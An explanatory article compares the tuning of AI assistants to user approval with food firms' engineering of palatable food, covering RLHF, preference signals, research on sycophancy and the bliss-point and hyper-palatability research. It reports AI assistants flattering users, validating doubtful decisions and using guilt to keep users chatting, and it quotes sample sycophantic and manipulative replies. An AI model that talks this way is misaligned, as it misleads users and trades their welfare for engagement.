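# Commercial engagement optimization as a driver of sycophantic and emotionally manipulative AI assistants, compared with the engineering of palatable food

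## How foods and AI assistants are tuned to what people like

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language. Companies decide how their assistants should answer partly by recording people's reactions, such as which of two answers a person prefers, whether a user presses a thumbs-up button, and whether that user comes back the next day. Any measure of what people like or choose is a preference signal. Food manufacturers used preference signals, such as taste scores and repeat purchases, long before chatbots existed. Critics of the food industry argue that tuning recipes to these signals produced food that people eat too much of, and critics of the AI industry now argue that tuning assistants to users' approval produces flattery and emotional manipulation.

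### Sycophancy and emotional manipulation

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user beyond what the facts or good judgment support. Suppose a user wants to put her savings into a friend's café. She pastes in the accounts, which show a loss every month for the past year, and adds that she has a good feeling about it. "Trust that instinct, this is a wonderful investment" would be sycophantic. "I can see why you want to back her, but the café lost money every month last year, and I would want to know what will change" is just as friendly but not sycophantic. Calling the investment reasonable would have been ordinary agreement if the accounts had shown a steady profit.

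*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into a test, under which an answer is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or a self-image. The answer shifts towards that cue. The shift makes the answer less accurate or its judgment worse, for instance because a doubtful premise goes unexamined. The friendly warning about the café doesn't shift towards the user's hope, so it isn't sycophantic. Agreement over a profitable café matches her hope but doesn't make the judgment worse, so it isn't sycophantic either.

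Researchers disagree about how broadly to define sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, count only agreement with a false stance, which is easier to measure but leaves out empty compliments. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats agreement and praise as separate behaviors because a model can do either without the other. For example, an assistant might call a student's proof brilliant while pointing out that it fails.

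Courtesy also makes sycophancy harder to measure. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, took comments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases where the top comment told the person that they had. They had a language model rewrite the comments in a more considerate style with the same verdict. The rewrites kept the verdict in about 98% of cases but scored much higher on common measures of "social" sycophancy, which look for signs such as validation and indirect phrasing. Some published rates of sycophancy therefore probably include a good deal of politeness. People can also prefer the more pleasant of two answers without wanting to be flattered. In a second experiment, 200 participants rated the considerate rewrites of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. For comments originally written by a model,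 the gain was only 0.13 points.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives some idea of how common sycophancy is under a stricter definition. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It flagged 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and 25% of those about relationships. The classifier was itself a Claude model, and Anthropic's staff checked only a small subset of its results by hand.

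Unlike sycophancy, which bends towards what the user already thinks, emotional manipulation uses feelings such as guilt or fear of missing out to push the user towards something they had not chosen. For example, a chatbot might try to stop a user leaving by answering "good night" with "Leaving already? I was just about to tell you something". In its Model Spec, a public rulebook for its models, OpenAI (2025) forbids steering users in pursuit of an agenda, including by psychological manipulation, and separately forbids escalating emotional closeness unprompted. In one of its examples, a user mentions feeling lonely, and an acceptable reply offers to talk and asks what would help. In the unacceptable reply, which plenty of lonely people might rate higher, the assistant says it wishes it could hold the user and tells them how special they are.

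### How an assistant is made

Developers begin by pre-training a model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. Nobody rates its answers at this stage, so it picks up human habits only from the text, which includes a fair amount of flattery.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later steps in training ChatGPT. The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or existing models. The writers' idea of a good answer shapes the assistant at this stage, but no one is reacting to the assistant's own answers yet.

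Preference training uses people's reactions to train the assistant. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It scores each answer, and a larger gap between two scores means that people are predicted to be more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The assistant then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This way, a limited number of human choices can guide a very large amount of training. An alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

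Reward can also come from sources other than raters' choices. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and compliance with its Model Spec alongside whether users like the answers, and says the weight given to each shapes the model's final behavior. In an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It withdrew the update within days because it was too flattering. Anthropic has had one copy of Claude grade another's answers to invented relationship questions against the company's written principles, a score that doesn't directly include users' approval.

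Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs an A/B test, an experiment that gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares how they respond. It tries the candidate model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their usage patterns. The results help the company decide whether to release the model, even if they aren't used to change it. A company could therefore select a flattering assistant without having trained it to flatter.

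The signals in this process measure different things. Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions and can follow written instructions about what to reward. A thumbs-up comes from a user with a real problem, but only some users bother to click. In side-by-side votes, ordinary users choose between two answers to their own request, using whatever standard they like. A return visit measures engagement, meaning how much people use a product, rather than their opinion of it. Companies also track engagement through conversation length and the number of people active each day.

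OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent and clicks as measures of success, but says that the company does watch whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful. People also return out of habit or loneliness, and those visits are counted the same way. Companies have not made public how closely they have studied the link between flattery and return visits. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists, among its questions for companies, whether they have run A/B tests of sycophantic against non-sycophantic behavior, and what happened to engagement, retention and paid subscriptions.

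Food development has a simpler version of the same loop. A firm working on a new snack makes several variants, perhaps one with a little more salt and another with a little less sugar, and tasters score how much they like each. The firm sells the variant that scores best, provided it can make it at the right price, and then watches whether customers buy it again. Tasters correspond roughly to paid raters, and repeat purchases to return visits. The scores also have a similar limitation, because a taster who has had two mouthfuls cannot report what the snack does to someone who eats it every day for ten years.

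### Liking something now and being better off later

Long-term welfare is how well a person's life goes over time, as distinct from what they like or choose in the moment. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment myopia" for training on momentary satisfaction and assuming that long-term benefit will follow. Among other evidence, it cites a year-long study by Upol Ehsan and colleagues of cancer specialists using AI. The study found early gains in productivity alongside a gradual loss of expertise, so a satisfaction rating in the first month would have reflected only the gains.

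The assumption is often harmless. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that preference training works well where people can judge success immediately, such as whether code runs. The assumption is less reliable for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the answer a person wants to hear may not be the one that helps. Developers still use short-term signals in these areas because a vote between two answers is immediate and easy to collect. Regret, or progress towards a goal, shows up weeks later, if anyone measures it at all, and by then dozens of conversations and everything else in the person's life have contributed to it. Engineers call this a credit-assignment problem, because it is hard to tell from a late and noisy result which answer the training procedure should reward.

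Measuring use over a longer period does not fix this. Denton and colleagues point to recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media and video sites. Their designers first optimized for clicks and likes, found that these diverged from users' longer-term interests, and moved to "long-term value". In practice that mostly meant retention, which can rise along with compulsive use. Askell and Carlsmith make a similar point in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to for the good it does them and not out of compulsion. A count of return visits could not show whether Anthropic had achieved this aim.

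One objection is that companies and researchers have no standing to tell people they are wrong about what they like. Anderson and colleagues respond by proposing an opt-in mode with pushback that users can overrule. Another reply is that users are often in conflict with themselves, because they want something and also wish they didn't want it.

### Inconsistent preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, build a mathematical model of that conflict. They start with a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine. The host mistakenly treats what people do as proof of what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference.

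The model applies this to a person scrolling through posts or videos, and divides the person into two decision-makers. An impulsive self ("system 1") reacts only to the item on the screen. A forward-looking self ("system 2") weighs the visit against other uses of the time. Kleinberg and colleagues count the second self's preferences as the person's real ones, so the standard of welfare is the user's own considered view. Four quantities drive the result:

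- *v* is the average value of an item to the forward-looking self.
- *W* is the value of the time it takes, had the person spent it elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the forward-looking self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the person goes straight on to the next one. The model's name for this is "moreishness".

A visit then has two phases. In the first, the forward-looking self is still getting something out of it. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item yields a net *v* − *W*. In the second phase that self is done, but the impulsive one keeps going for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which wastes time worth *W*. Adding the phases together gives:

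Session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Moreishness appears in both lines, with a plus sign in the first and a minus sign in the second. Take *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, and let the platform make its content steadily more moreish:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Average session (items) | Welfare from the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
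| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Engagement doubles while the benefit to the user disappears. Just past the peak, the forward-looking self can tell that a visit will do more harm than good and stops coming. This is the model's explanation for why some people use a service heavily and then abruptly delete their accounts. If the platform had instead improved its content, leaving *p* at zero and raising *q* to 0.9, the average session would also have been 10 items long, but with a welfare of 10. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell these two cases apart, and both changes would look equally good in an A/B test on session length.

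Moreishness is not always bad in the model. When more moreish content is also more valuable, engagement and welfare can rise together for a while before they diverge. Moreishness also differs from addiction, because the model leaves out any lasting effect of past use on the user. Kleinberg and colleagues note two limits of the food comparison: a restaurant knows the nutritional content of what it serves, while a platform usually has no direct measure of what its content does for people, and the platform chooses from a far larger and faster-changing range of options.

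The model fits assistants less well than video feeds. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a later paper on the same kind of conflict, extends its framework to language models that optimize for human approval. But a person usually has to type something before an assistant answers again, which gives the forward-looking self more chances to stop. A thumbs-up also requires a judgment, however quick, while another minute of scrolling may not. For assistants, the model applies best to return visits and conversation length, and less directly to raters' comparisons.

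The model also complicates the argument that commerce is to blame, because its platform has no profit motive. The platform tries only to make its users better off, but it harms them because it treats engagement as evidence of welfare. A charity that used return visits to guide changes to its assistant could make the same mistake.

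## Three explanations of why assistants flatter

Most writers on why assistants flatter favor one of three explanations: flattery makes money, flattery is a training mistake, or users like a warm assistant and companies are right to provide one. Several accept parts of more than one. Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If flattery makes money, a company that removes it may lose users to one that doesn't, and a regulator may have to intervene. If it is a training mistake, engineers can correct it themselves. If users have good reasons for what they like, much of the supposed problem may not need correcting.

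### Flattery makes money

Suppose two companies offer equally capable assistants, and the woman who wants to put her savings into a friend's café tries both. One points out that the café loses money every month, while the other tells her to trust her instinct. She finds the flattering assistant more supportive and keeps using it. If enough people do the same, the company with the candid assistant loses customers, even if nobody at either company set out to flatter anyone.

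Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, base this argument on experiments about personal conflicts. Participants trusted a flattering assistant more and said they were more likely to use it again, although it left them less willing to make amends. The paper describes this as creating "perverse incentives", because "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement". Training on immediate satisfaction can make a model more flattering without anyone intending it. Developers who notice the change have little reason to reverse it, since it helps them attract and keep users. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and suggest that regulators could require companies to test models for sycophancy before release.

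The argument depends on companies being under pressure to keep their users. In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Miranda Bogen explains where that pressure might come from. Bogen, who used to work at Meta, runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group. She argues that language models all work in much the same way, so users can easily switch when a competitor releases a better one. Companies therefore look for "stickiness". An assistant that remembers a user's work schedule, health worries and family quarrels is harder to leave. Companies also need to raise money for computing power, which adds to the pressure, especially for those that have not yet gone public.

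Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, published the essay and wrote its introduction. She expects companies to keep pushing personalization, both to make their products more useful and to lock users in, and she doubts that anyone is on track to understand the harms. She and Bogen show that companies have a motive to keep users, but neither says that companies use flattery to do so, and flattery is only one of several ways.

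Gretchen Krueger worked on policy research at OpenAI in 2020, when the companion app Replika was using the company's language model and many Replika users were falling in love with their chatbots. When she asked the model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, some of its answers gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". This makes it harder to describe later harms as a complete surprise. But the 2020 warnings were about vulnerable people growing dependent on a chatbot, which is a different problem from everyday flattery, and knowing about a risk does not show that a company took it for money.

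Arianna Huffington, the founder of the Huffington Post, makes the comparison with food most directly in her *Time* essay *The Problem With AI Flattering Us* (2026), which calls sycophantic AI "ultraprocessed information" that tastes great but does not nourish. A snack maker can encourage overeating without intending to, just by keeping the recipes that sell, and a rival that cuts the salt on its own may lose sales. Huffington goes further than Cheng and colleagues by describing "endless engagement" as the point of the conversation. She also cites the anthropologist Webb Keane, who calls sycophancy a new kind of "dark pattern", a term for deliberate interface tricks such as a hidden unsubscribe link. The commercial argument doesn't depend on this claim about intent, which is much harder to prove.

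Commercial pressure could even lead assistants to flatter users who don't enjoy it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model in which nobody rewards agreement. A company advertises how well its assistant does at, say, graduate-level mathematics. A user with a question about property can't tell whether the assistant is equally good at that, and the company wants her to think it is.

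Suppose she expects a new kitchen to add $20,000 to her home's value, while the evidence the assistant finds points to $30,000. An assistant as reliable as advertised might put 80% of the weight on the evidence and 20% on her expectation, and answer $28,000. One that is weaker on property should give its evidence less weight, perhaps 50%, which makes its honest answer $25,000. An answer further from her expectation is therefore a sign of reliability, so a company that wants the weaker assistant to pass for the better one has a reason to make it exaggerate. With these weights, Cheng and Reshidi's equations put the company's best answer at about $26,300 if she never checks. If she checks every answer, exaggerating is riskier, and the best answer falls to about $25,500.

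People don't check every answer equally. She may accept $21,000 without a thought but look up $28,000. A check hurts the weaker assistant on average, because its answers tend to be further from the truth. The company therefore gains from answers close to what she already believes, since she checks those less often. If she checks surprising answers often enough compared with unsurprising ones, some of the answers that are best for the company fall below the honest figure of $25,000. Those answers are sycophantic, even though she never asked for agreement or enjoyed it.

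Unlike an explanation based only on what users enjoy, this one also predicts that sycophancy will vary with the assistant's reliability on each topic. It applies only to answers that lean towards a user's beliefs, so it doesn't explain why an assistant calls a dull question brilliant. It also doesn't show that any company trains its assistant this way.

### Flattery is a mistake in training

Engineers often describe flattery as a side effect. In its account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI says that it is always experimenting with new reward signals, but that "each one has its quirks". For example, a thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong with an answer, but a thumbs-up can mean that the answer was good or that it was agreeable.

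That update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This could happen without anyone wanting more flattery, much as a cook can add stock, soy sauce and cheese to a soup, each of which would improve it alone, and find the result far too salty.

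If the problem is a bad mixture, the remedy is better measurement. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch, even when users in an A/B test like the model. Some evidence suggests that this kind of work can succeed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Other researchers have reduced sycophancy in finished models by training them further on artificial examples.

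Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, trace flattery to an earlier stage of training. They examined three small models whose makers publish every step of training, and found that the models were on average about as sycophantic before preference training as at the end. On this account, an assistant learns to flatter mainly from the text and example conversations that developers give it, so adjusting the reward signals would come too late. The paper recommends choosing and editing training data with sycophancy in mind from the start.

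Yang and colleagues also argue that if sycophancy comes from example conversations, the developers who selected those conversations are responsible for it. The usual account, in which raters prefer flattery and the model learns to supply it, makes sycophancy look like the public's fault. Yang and colleagues add that developers tend to benefit from the extra engagement of a sycophantic model, while users are most likely to suffer from it.

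Someone can therefore accept both the training explanation and much of the commercial one. A company might train flattery into a model by accident and keep it because removing it would drive users away. A snack maker could likewise inherit a salty family recipe and keep the salt because the saltier version sells.

The training explanation has the most difficulty accounting for which mistakes companies catch. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI had release tests for mathematics and coding but none for sycophancy, although its staff had already discussed the risk. An engineer might reasonably answer that coding is much easier to test. A critic would reply that companies first build tests for the abilities that sell the product, in which case the lack of a sycophancy test also had a commercial cause.

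### Users choose it

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported, and treats return visits as a sign of usefulness. In its 2025 statement on what it optimizes for, OpenAI wrote, "Our goals are aligned with yours." The business case is that a user who gets real help will want more of it and keep paying for a subscription. Less time spent in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked, since someone who has prepared for a hard talk with a boss can then close the app.

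Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, made the same case in an interview with Heath, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, shortly after GPT-5's release. He said the product was free and people who liked it could subscribe. "There's no other angle there," he said, so the company had no particular incentive to maximize the time people spent. Social media companies, by contrast, can show more advertisements when people stay longer. A subscriber who chats for another hour pays nothing extra and uses computing power. Turley also argued that decisions driven by very short-term metrics usually ruin a product. On this view, flattery hurts the company, because the woman who lost her savings on the café would eventually cancel.

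But she has to realize that the assistant's advice was bad, and she may just as well blame the economy or her friend. A subscription also rewards return visits, even if it doesn't reward long ones. And the business has changed since Turley spoke. OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to The Star's *A former OpenAI researcher just issued a warning about ChatGPT ads* (2026). The researcher, Zoë Hitzig, had spent two years helping to shape the company's models and pricing. She warned, as quoted by Gizmodo, that OpenAI was building an economic engine with "strong incentives to override its own rules". Her warning is about what the company may do later, so it can't explain flattery that predates the advertisements, but it does weaken the claim that the business model protects users.

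A separate argument for this view is that adults should be free to do what they want, and this would apply even if companies did profit from flattery. Some OpenAI employees made this argument during the debate about Replika in 2020. It became stronger in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and many users protested. Some said the new model was colder. Heath read Turley posts from people who felt they had lost their only friend overnight. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, although Turley said overall usage was growing well without it. The company has since let users choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

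It is not entirely clear what these users valued. Many missed GPT-4o's warmth, and others may have missed being agreed with. An assistant can be warm while telling people that they are wrong, as the considerate rewrites of Reddit comments showed. Turley didn't treat the users' attachment as a success. He said that an assistant that becomes someone's only and best friend was not "the type of thing that I wanted to build", and called it a side effect to study closely.

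For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT, and closely read those that dealt with sycophancy. People dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming answers, and the researchers conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be misguided. The praise irritated other users, who gave ChatGPT a more critical persona to play, or put the same question to Claude or Gemini and compared the answers.

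This suggests that at least some users can recognize flattery and decide how much of it they want. But people who post about flattery have already noticed it, so their posts can't be used to estimate how many others haven't. Some posters also compared their need for ChatGPT's validation to an addiction. An article by Caddy (2026) is titled *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits*. A person who says this is making an informed choice, but the party guest could say much the same about the bowl of potato chips.

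The best experimental support for trusting users comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before some of these decisions, they chatted with an ordinary assistant or with one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The researchers also sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and saw no rise in sycophancy over time. If competition always rewarded more flattery, participants should have preferred the more sycophantic assistant, and sycophancy should have risen over time.

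Their findings seem to conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, possibly because the two teams made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared an assistant that approved of the user's actions with one that disapproved of them, with no neutral version. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a very sycophantic assistant with an ordinary one that was already moderately sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for what the user was inclined to do than against it. People may like some flattery but dislike a lot of it.

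Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation that people like best. If so, competition would keep flattery from growing but would not reduce it. Food developers use the same phrase for the amount of sugar that tasters like best, and a soft drink with that amount can still contain too much sugar.

### Questions that divide them

These explanations differ on five questions, and evidence can help answer all of them. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answers to the others. For instance, even if ratings contribute little to flattery, companies might still choose the more flattering of two finished models.

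- Do ratings cause flattery? Cheng and colleagues think that training on users' satisfaction has probably already made models more flattering. Yang and colleagues think that most of the flattery comes earlier. Comparing the same model before and after preference training can help to settle this, although example answers written by other assistants may carry over flattery that those assistants learned from ratings.

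- Do companies select for engagement? The revealing cases are those in which a more flattering version brought more people back and staff had to decide whether to release it. Records of such decisions are better evidence than a company's description of its goals.

- Are users harmed? Someone who defends user choice can grant that people like flattery and that companies profit from it, and still hold that it does little damage, or that serious damage is limited to a small group. Satisfaction scores can't answer this. Researchers have to measure what people believe and do afterwards, preferably against people who used no assistant at all.

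- Does the food parallel hold? It could fail on the food side, if tuning recipes to people's taste turned out not to cause overeating. It could also fail because assistants are different. A user can ask an assistant to be blunter, and nobody can ask a cookie to be less sweet. On the other hand, weight gain shows up on a scale, while a person may never trace a broken friendship back to bad advice.

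- Is outside pressure needed? The case for regulation is strongest if flattery both harms users and brings in money, because a company that acted alone would then be punished for it. If flattery harms users but doesn't bring in money, better tests and some public embarrassment might be enough. If it does little harm, a setting that lets adults choose their assistant's manner may be all that most of them need.

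## How food firms engineered liking, and whether it caused overeating

The comparison between assistants and snack foods assumes that food firms tuned their recipes to people's taste, and that people overate as a result. One of the industry's best-known consultants has openly described this tuning, but nutrition scientists still disagree about whether it caused the overeating.

### Finding the bliss point

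In *Picking Consumers' Brains with Mind Genomics*, an IFT article from about 2011 for food technologists, market researchers Howard Moskowitz and Michele Reisner write that by the 1960s a food had to score well with consumers on a standard scale, such as one with nine points. A firm can't tell from such scores whether a recipe it hasn't made yet would do better.

Moskowitz, who trained at Harvard in psychophysics (the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people sense), found a way to answer that question. In early experiments he described to the documentary maker Retro Report, he gave people about eight sugar solutions of different strengths and asked them to rate how sweet each one tasted and how much they liked it. As the sugar increased, liking rose to a peak, called the bliss point, and then fell.

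Suppose a firm is developing a lemonade. It makes five versions that differ only in sugar, and tasters score each one from 1 to 9.

| Sugar (grams per 100 ml) | Average liking |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 6.8 |
| 12 | 6.0 |

The 8-gram version scores best, but the firm can learn more by fitting a smooth curve to all five scores. The simplest curve with a single peak is a quadratic. If *s* is the grams of sugar, the best fit is:

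Liking = −2.24 + 2.035*s* − 0.1125*s*²

The curve peaks where a little more sugar no longer changes the score, at *s* = 2.035 ÷ (2 × 0.1125), or about 9 grams. The predicted score there is 7.0, but nobody has tasted that drink yet, so the firm makes a batch with 9 grams to check the prediction. A reward model similarly predicts what raters would think of an answer they have never seen.

In most foods, several ingredients matter, and the effect of each depends on the others. Extra salt might improve a garlicky pickle but ruin a plain one. Testing every combination of four ingredients at five levels each would take 625 recipes, so a developer picks a much smaller set that varies all the ingredients at once. The equation fitted to the results has terms for each ingredient and for their interactions.

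Moskowitz did this for Vlasic, a pickle maker that was losing customers to its rival Claussen. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why You Like What You Like*, he tested 45 combinations of garlic, salt, spices and oils and modeled how the mix affected people's liking. "So you had an optimum pickle," he said. In later taste tests, many people preferred spicier pickles than the ones Vlasic sold. The company brought out a "zesty" line, which Moskowitz calls the best-selling thing in history, though he is not a neutral judge of his own project.

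Moskowitz's work on Prego, a brand of spaghetti sauce, is better known for a different result. He told Retro Report that when he varied several ingredients, he found "groups of bliss points" rather than a single one. An average can hide such groups. Suppose that half of the lemonade tasters like 7 grams of sugar best and the other half like 11. If each half's scores follow a curve of the same shape as before, the two curves average to almost exactly the scores in the table. Each half would give the 9-gram drink about 7.0 and its own favorite 7.4, so a firm that knows about both groups can sell each the lemonade it prefers. Moskowitz says his approach led to three or four kinds of Prego, and eventually to 37.

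A researcher finds the groups by fitting a separate equation for each person and then grouping people with similar equations. Moskowitz and Reisner later used the same method on product descriptions instead of recipes. In one study, 241 people rated short mixtures of phrases about cheese. Sorting them by age or sex revealed little, but sorting by response pattern produced three groups, one of which cared a great deal about specific health benefits. So the method can also find customers for a healthier cheese. It maximizes whatever people respond to, and the firm decides which of the resulting products to sell.

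Moskowitz denies that his work made food addictive. "It just makes it delicious," he told Retro Report. His taste scores can't show whether he is right, because his tasters only tried samples.

### Hyper-palatable food

Palatability is how pleasant a food is to eat. Researchers who suspected that very palatable food causes overeating used to describe it loosely, as "fast food" or "sweets". Those labels include some salads and leave out chocolate trail mix. *Hyper-Palatable Foods* (Fazzino, Rohde and Sullivan, 2019) proposed numerical thresholds. A solid food is hyper-palatable if it meets both conditions in any row of this table.

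| Combination | First condition | Second condition | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat and sodium | More than 25% of calories from fat | Sodium at least 0.30% of weight | Bacon, hot dogs, pizza |
| Fat and sugar | More than 20% of calories from fat | More than 20% of calories from sugar | Cake, ice cream, brownies |
| Carbohydrates and sodium | More than 40% of calories from carbohydrates, leaving out sugar and fiber | Sodium at least 0.20% of weight | Crackers, pretzels, popcorn |

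People normally tire of a food as they eat it, which helps them stop. Fazzino and her co-authors suggest that combinations of fat, sugar, starch and salt weaken this effect and make a food more rewarding than any one of them could alone. They cite small experiments in which fat and salt together raised the amount people ate by up to 30%.

However, they based the thresholds on other scientists' descriptions of foods, not on measurements of eating. They searched the research literature for lists of foods described as highly palatable, which gave them 75 distinct items. They then looked up the foods' nutrients, plotted them, and drew boundaries around the clusters. The boundaries covered all but five of the items, which were sugary foods with little fat or salt, such as gummy bears and jam.

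Fazzino and colleagues applied the thresholds to a US government database of 7,757 foods and found that 62% met them. These included carrots glazed with sugar and cooked in butter, and about half of the products labeled as low or reduced in fat, sugar, salt or calories. No raw fruit, fresh meat or fresh fish met the thresholds.

Any sharp threshold produces some odd results. Suppose a 30-gram cookie contains 7 grams of fat, 10 of sugar, 10 of starch, 2 of protein and hardly any salt. Fat supplies 42% of its roughly 150 calories and sugar 26%, so it is hyper-palatable. If the baker replaces three grams of sugar with starch, sugar's share falls to 19% and the cookie no longer qualifies, but people probably wouldn't eat much less of it.

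### When tobacco companies owned food brands

In the 1980s, American tobacco firms bought several large food makers. Philip Morris owned Kraft General Foods, and RJ Reynolds owned Nabisco. Fazzino and three co-authors later applied the thresholds to data from 1988 to 2001, comparing 105 foods from tobacco-owned brands with 587 from other brands. The KU Life Span Institute's *Study Shows Food from Tobacco-owned brands more 'hyperpalatable' than competitors' food* reports that the tobacco-owned foods were 29% more likely to pass the threshold for fat and sodium, and 80% more likely to pass the threshold for carbohydrates and sodium.

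Because the comparison foods came from the same period, a general shift towards saltier food can't explain the gap. But the tobacco firms might have bought brands whose food was already salty, or they might have changed the recipes afterwards. Fazzino said the data can't show what the companies intended. By 2018, long after the tobacco firms had begun to sell their food businesses, hyper-palatable foods were common whether or not a tobacco company had once owned the brand. Competitors may have copied successful recipes or developed similar ones on their own, and the figures would look the same either way.

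Company records are better evidence of intent. Laura Schmidt, who studies tobacco archives at the University of California, San Francisco, has traced the development of Kraft's Lunchables boxed lunches. According to NPR's *Big tobacco hooked us on ultra-processed foods* (June 2026), she found that Philip Morris applied flavor technology it had used to make lower-nicotine cigarettes more palatable to lower-fat cheese and processed meat. She says the records show that the firms did this deliberately.

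These were lower-fat products, and some of the engineering behind them was a response to official health advice. The obesity researcher David Ludwig points out in *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* (2026) that in 1990 the US government asked food companies to offer at least 5,000 products with less fat. Companies replaced the fat with starch and sugar, then used additives to restore the texture and flavor. They still wanted the products to taste good so that people would buy them.

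### What happened when researchers fed people

To test whether such food makes people eat more, researchers have to control what people are offered and measure what they eat. Most of the controlled trials have tested ultra-processed food, a category that only partly overlaps with hyper-palatable food. The Nova classification, which sorts foods by processing rather than nutrients, defines ultra-processed food as industrially formulated. Homemade carrots with butter and sugar, for example, can be hyper-palatable but are not ultra-processed. Jun, Knowles and Fazzino (2025), in *Examination of hyper-palatable foods and their nutrient characteristics using globally crowdsourced data*, found that 50% of the American products they examined belonged to both categories.

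Kevin Hall, then at the US National Institutes of Health, led the first randomized trial of whether ultra-processed food causes overeating, reported in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019). Twenty adults lived in a hospital ward for four weeks. They ate mostly ultra-processed food for two weeks and no ultra-processed food for the other two, in random order. The meals on the two diets offered similar amounts of calories, sugar, fat, sodium and fiber. Staff offered each person about twice as much food as they needed, including snacks, told them to eat as much or as little as they liked, and weighed what was left.

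People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms over those two weeks and lost the same amount on the other diet. The extra calories came from fat and carbohydrates, while protein intake barely changed. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories each day, so the effect might shrink over a longer period, but the difference was still 459 calories a day in the second week of each diet.

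If people had eaten more because the food tasted better, they should have rated it as more pleasant. The ratings differed by 4.8 points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be chance. Hall and colleagues took this as a sign that greater palatability did not explain the extra eating. But with only 20 people, the trial could have missed a real difference of up to about ten points. People also rated the food after the first bite. If fat and salt work by making people tire of a food more slowly, a first-bite rating would not detect it.

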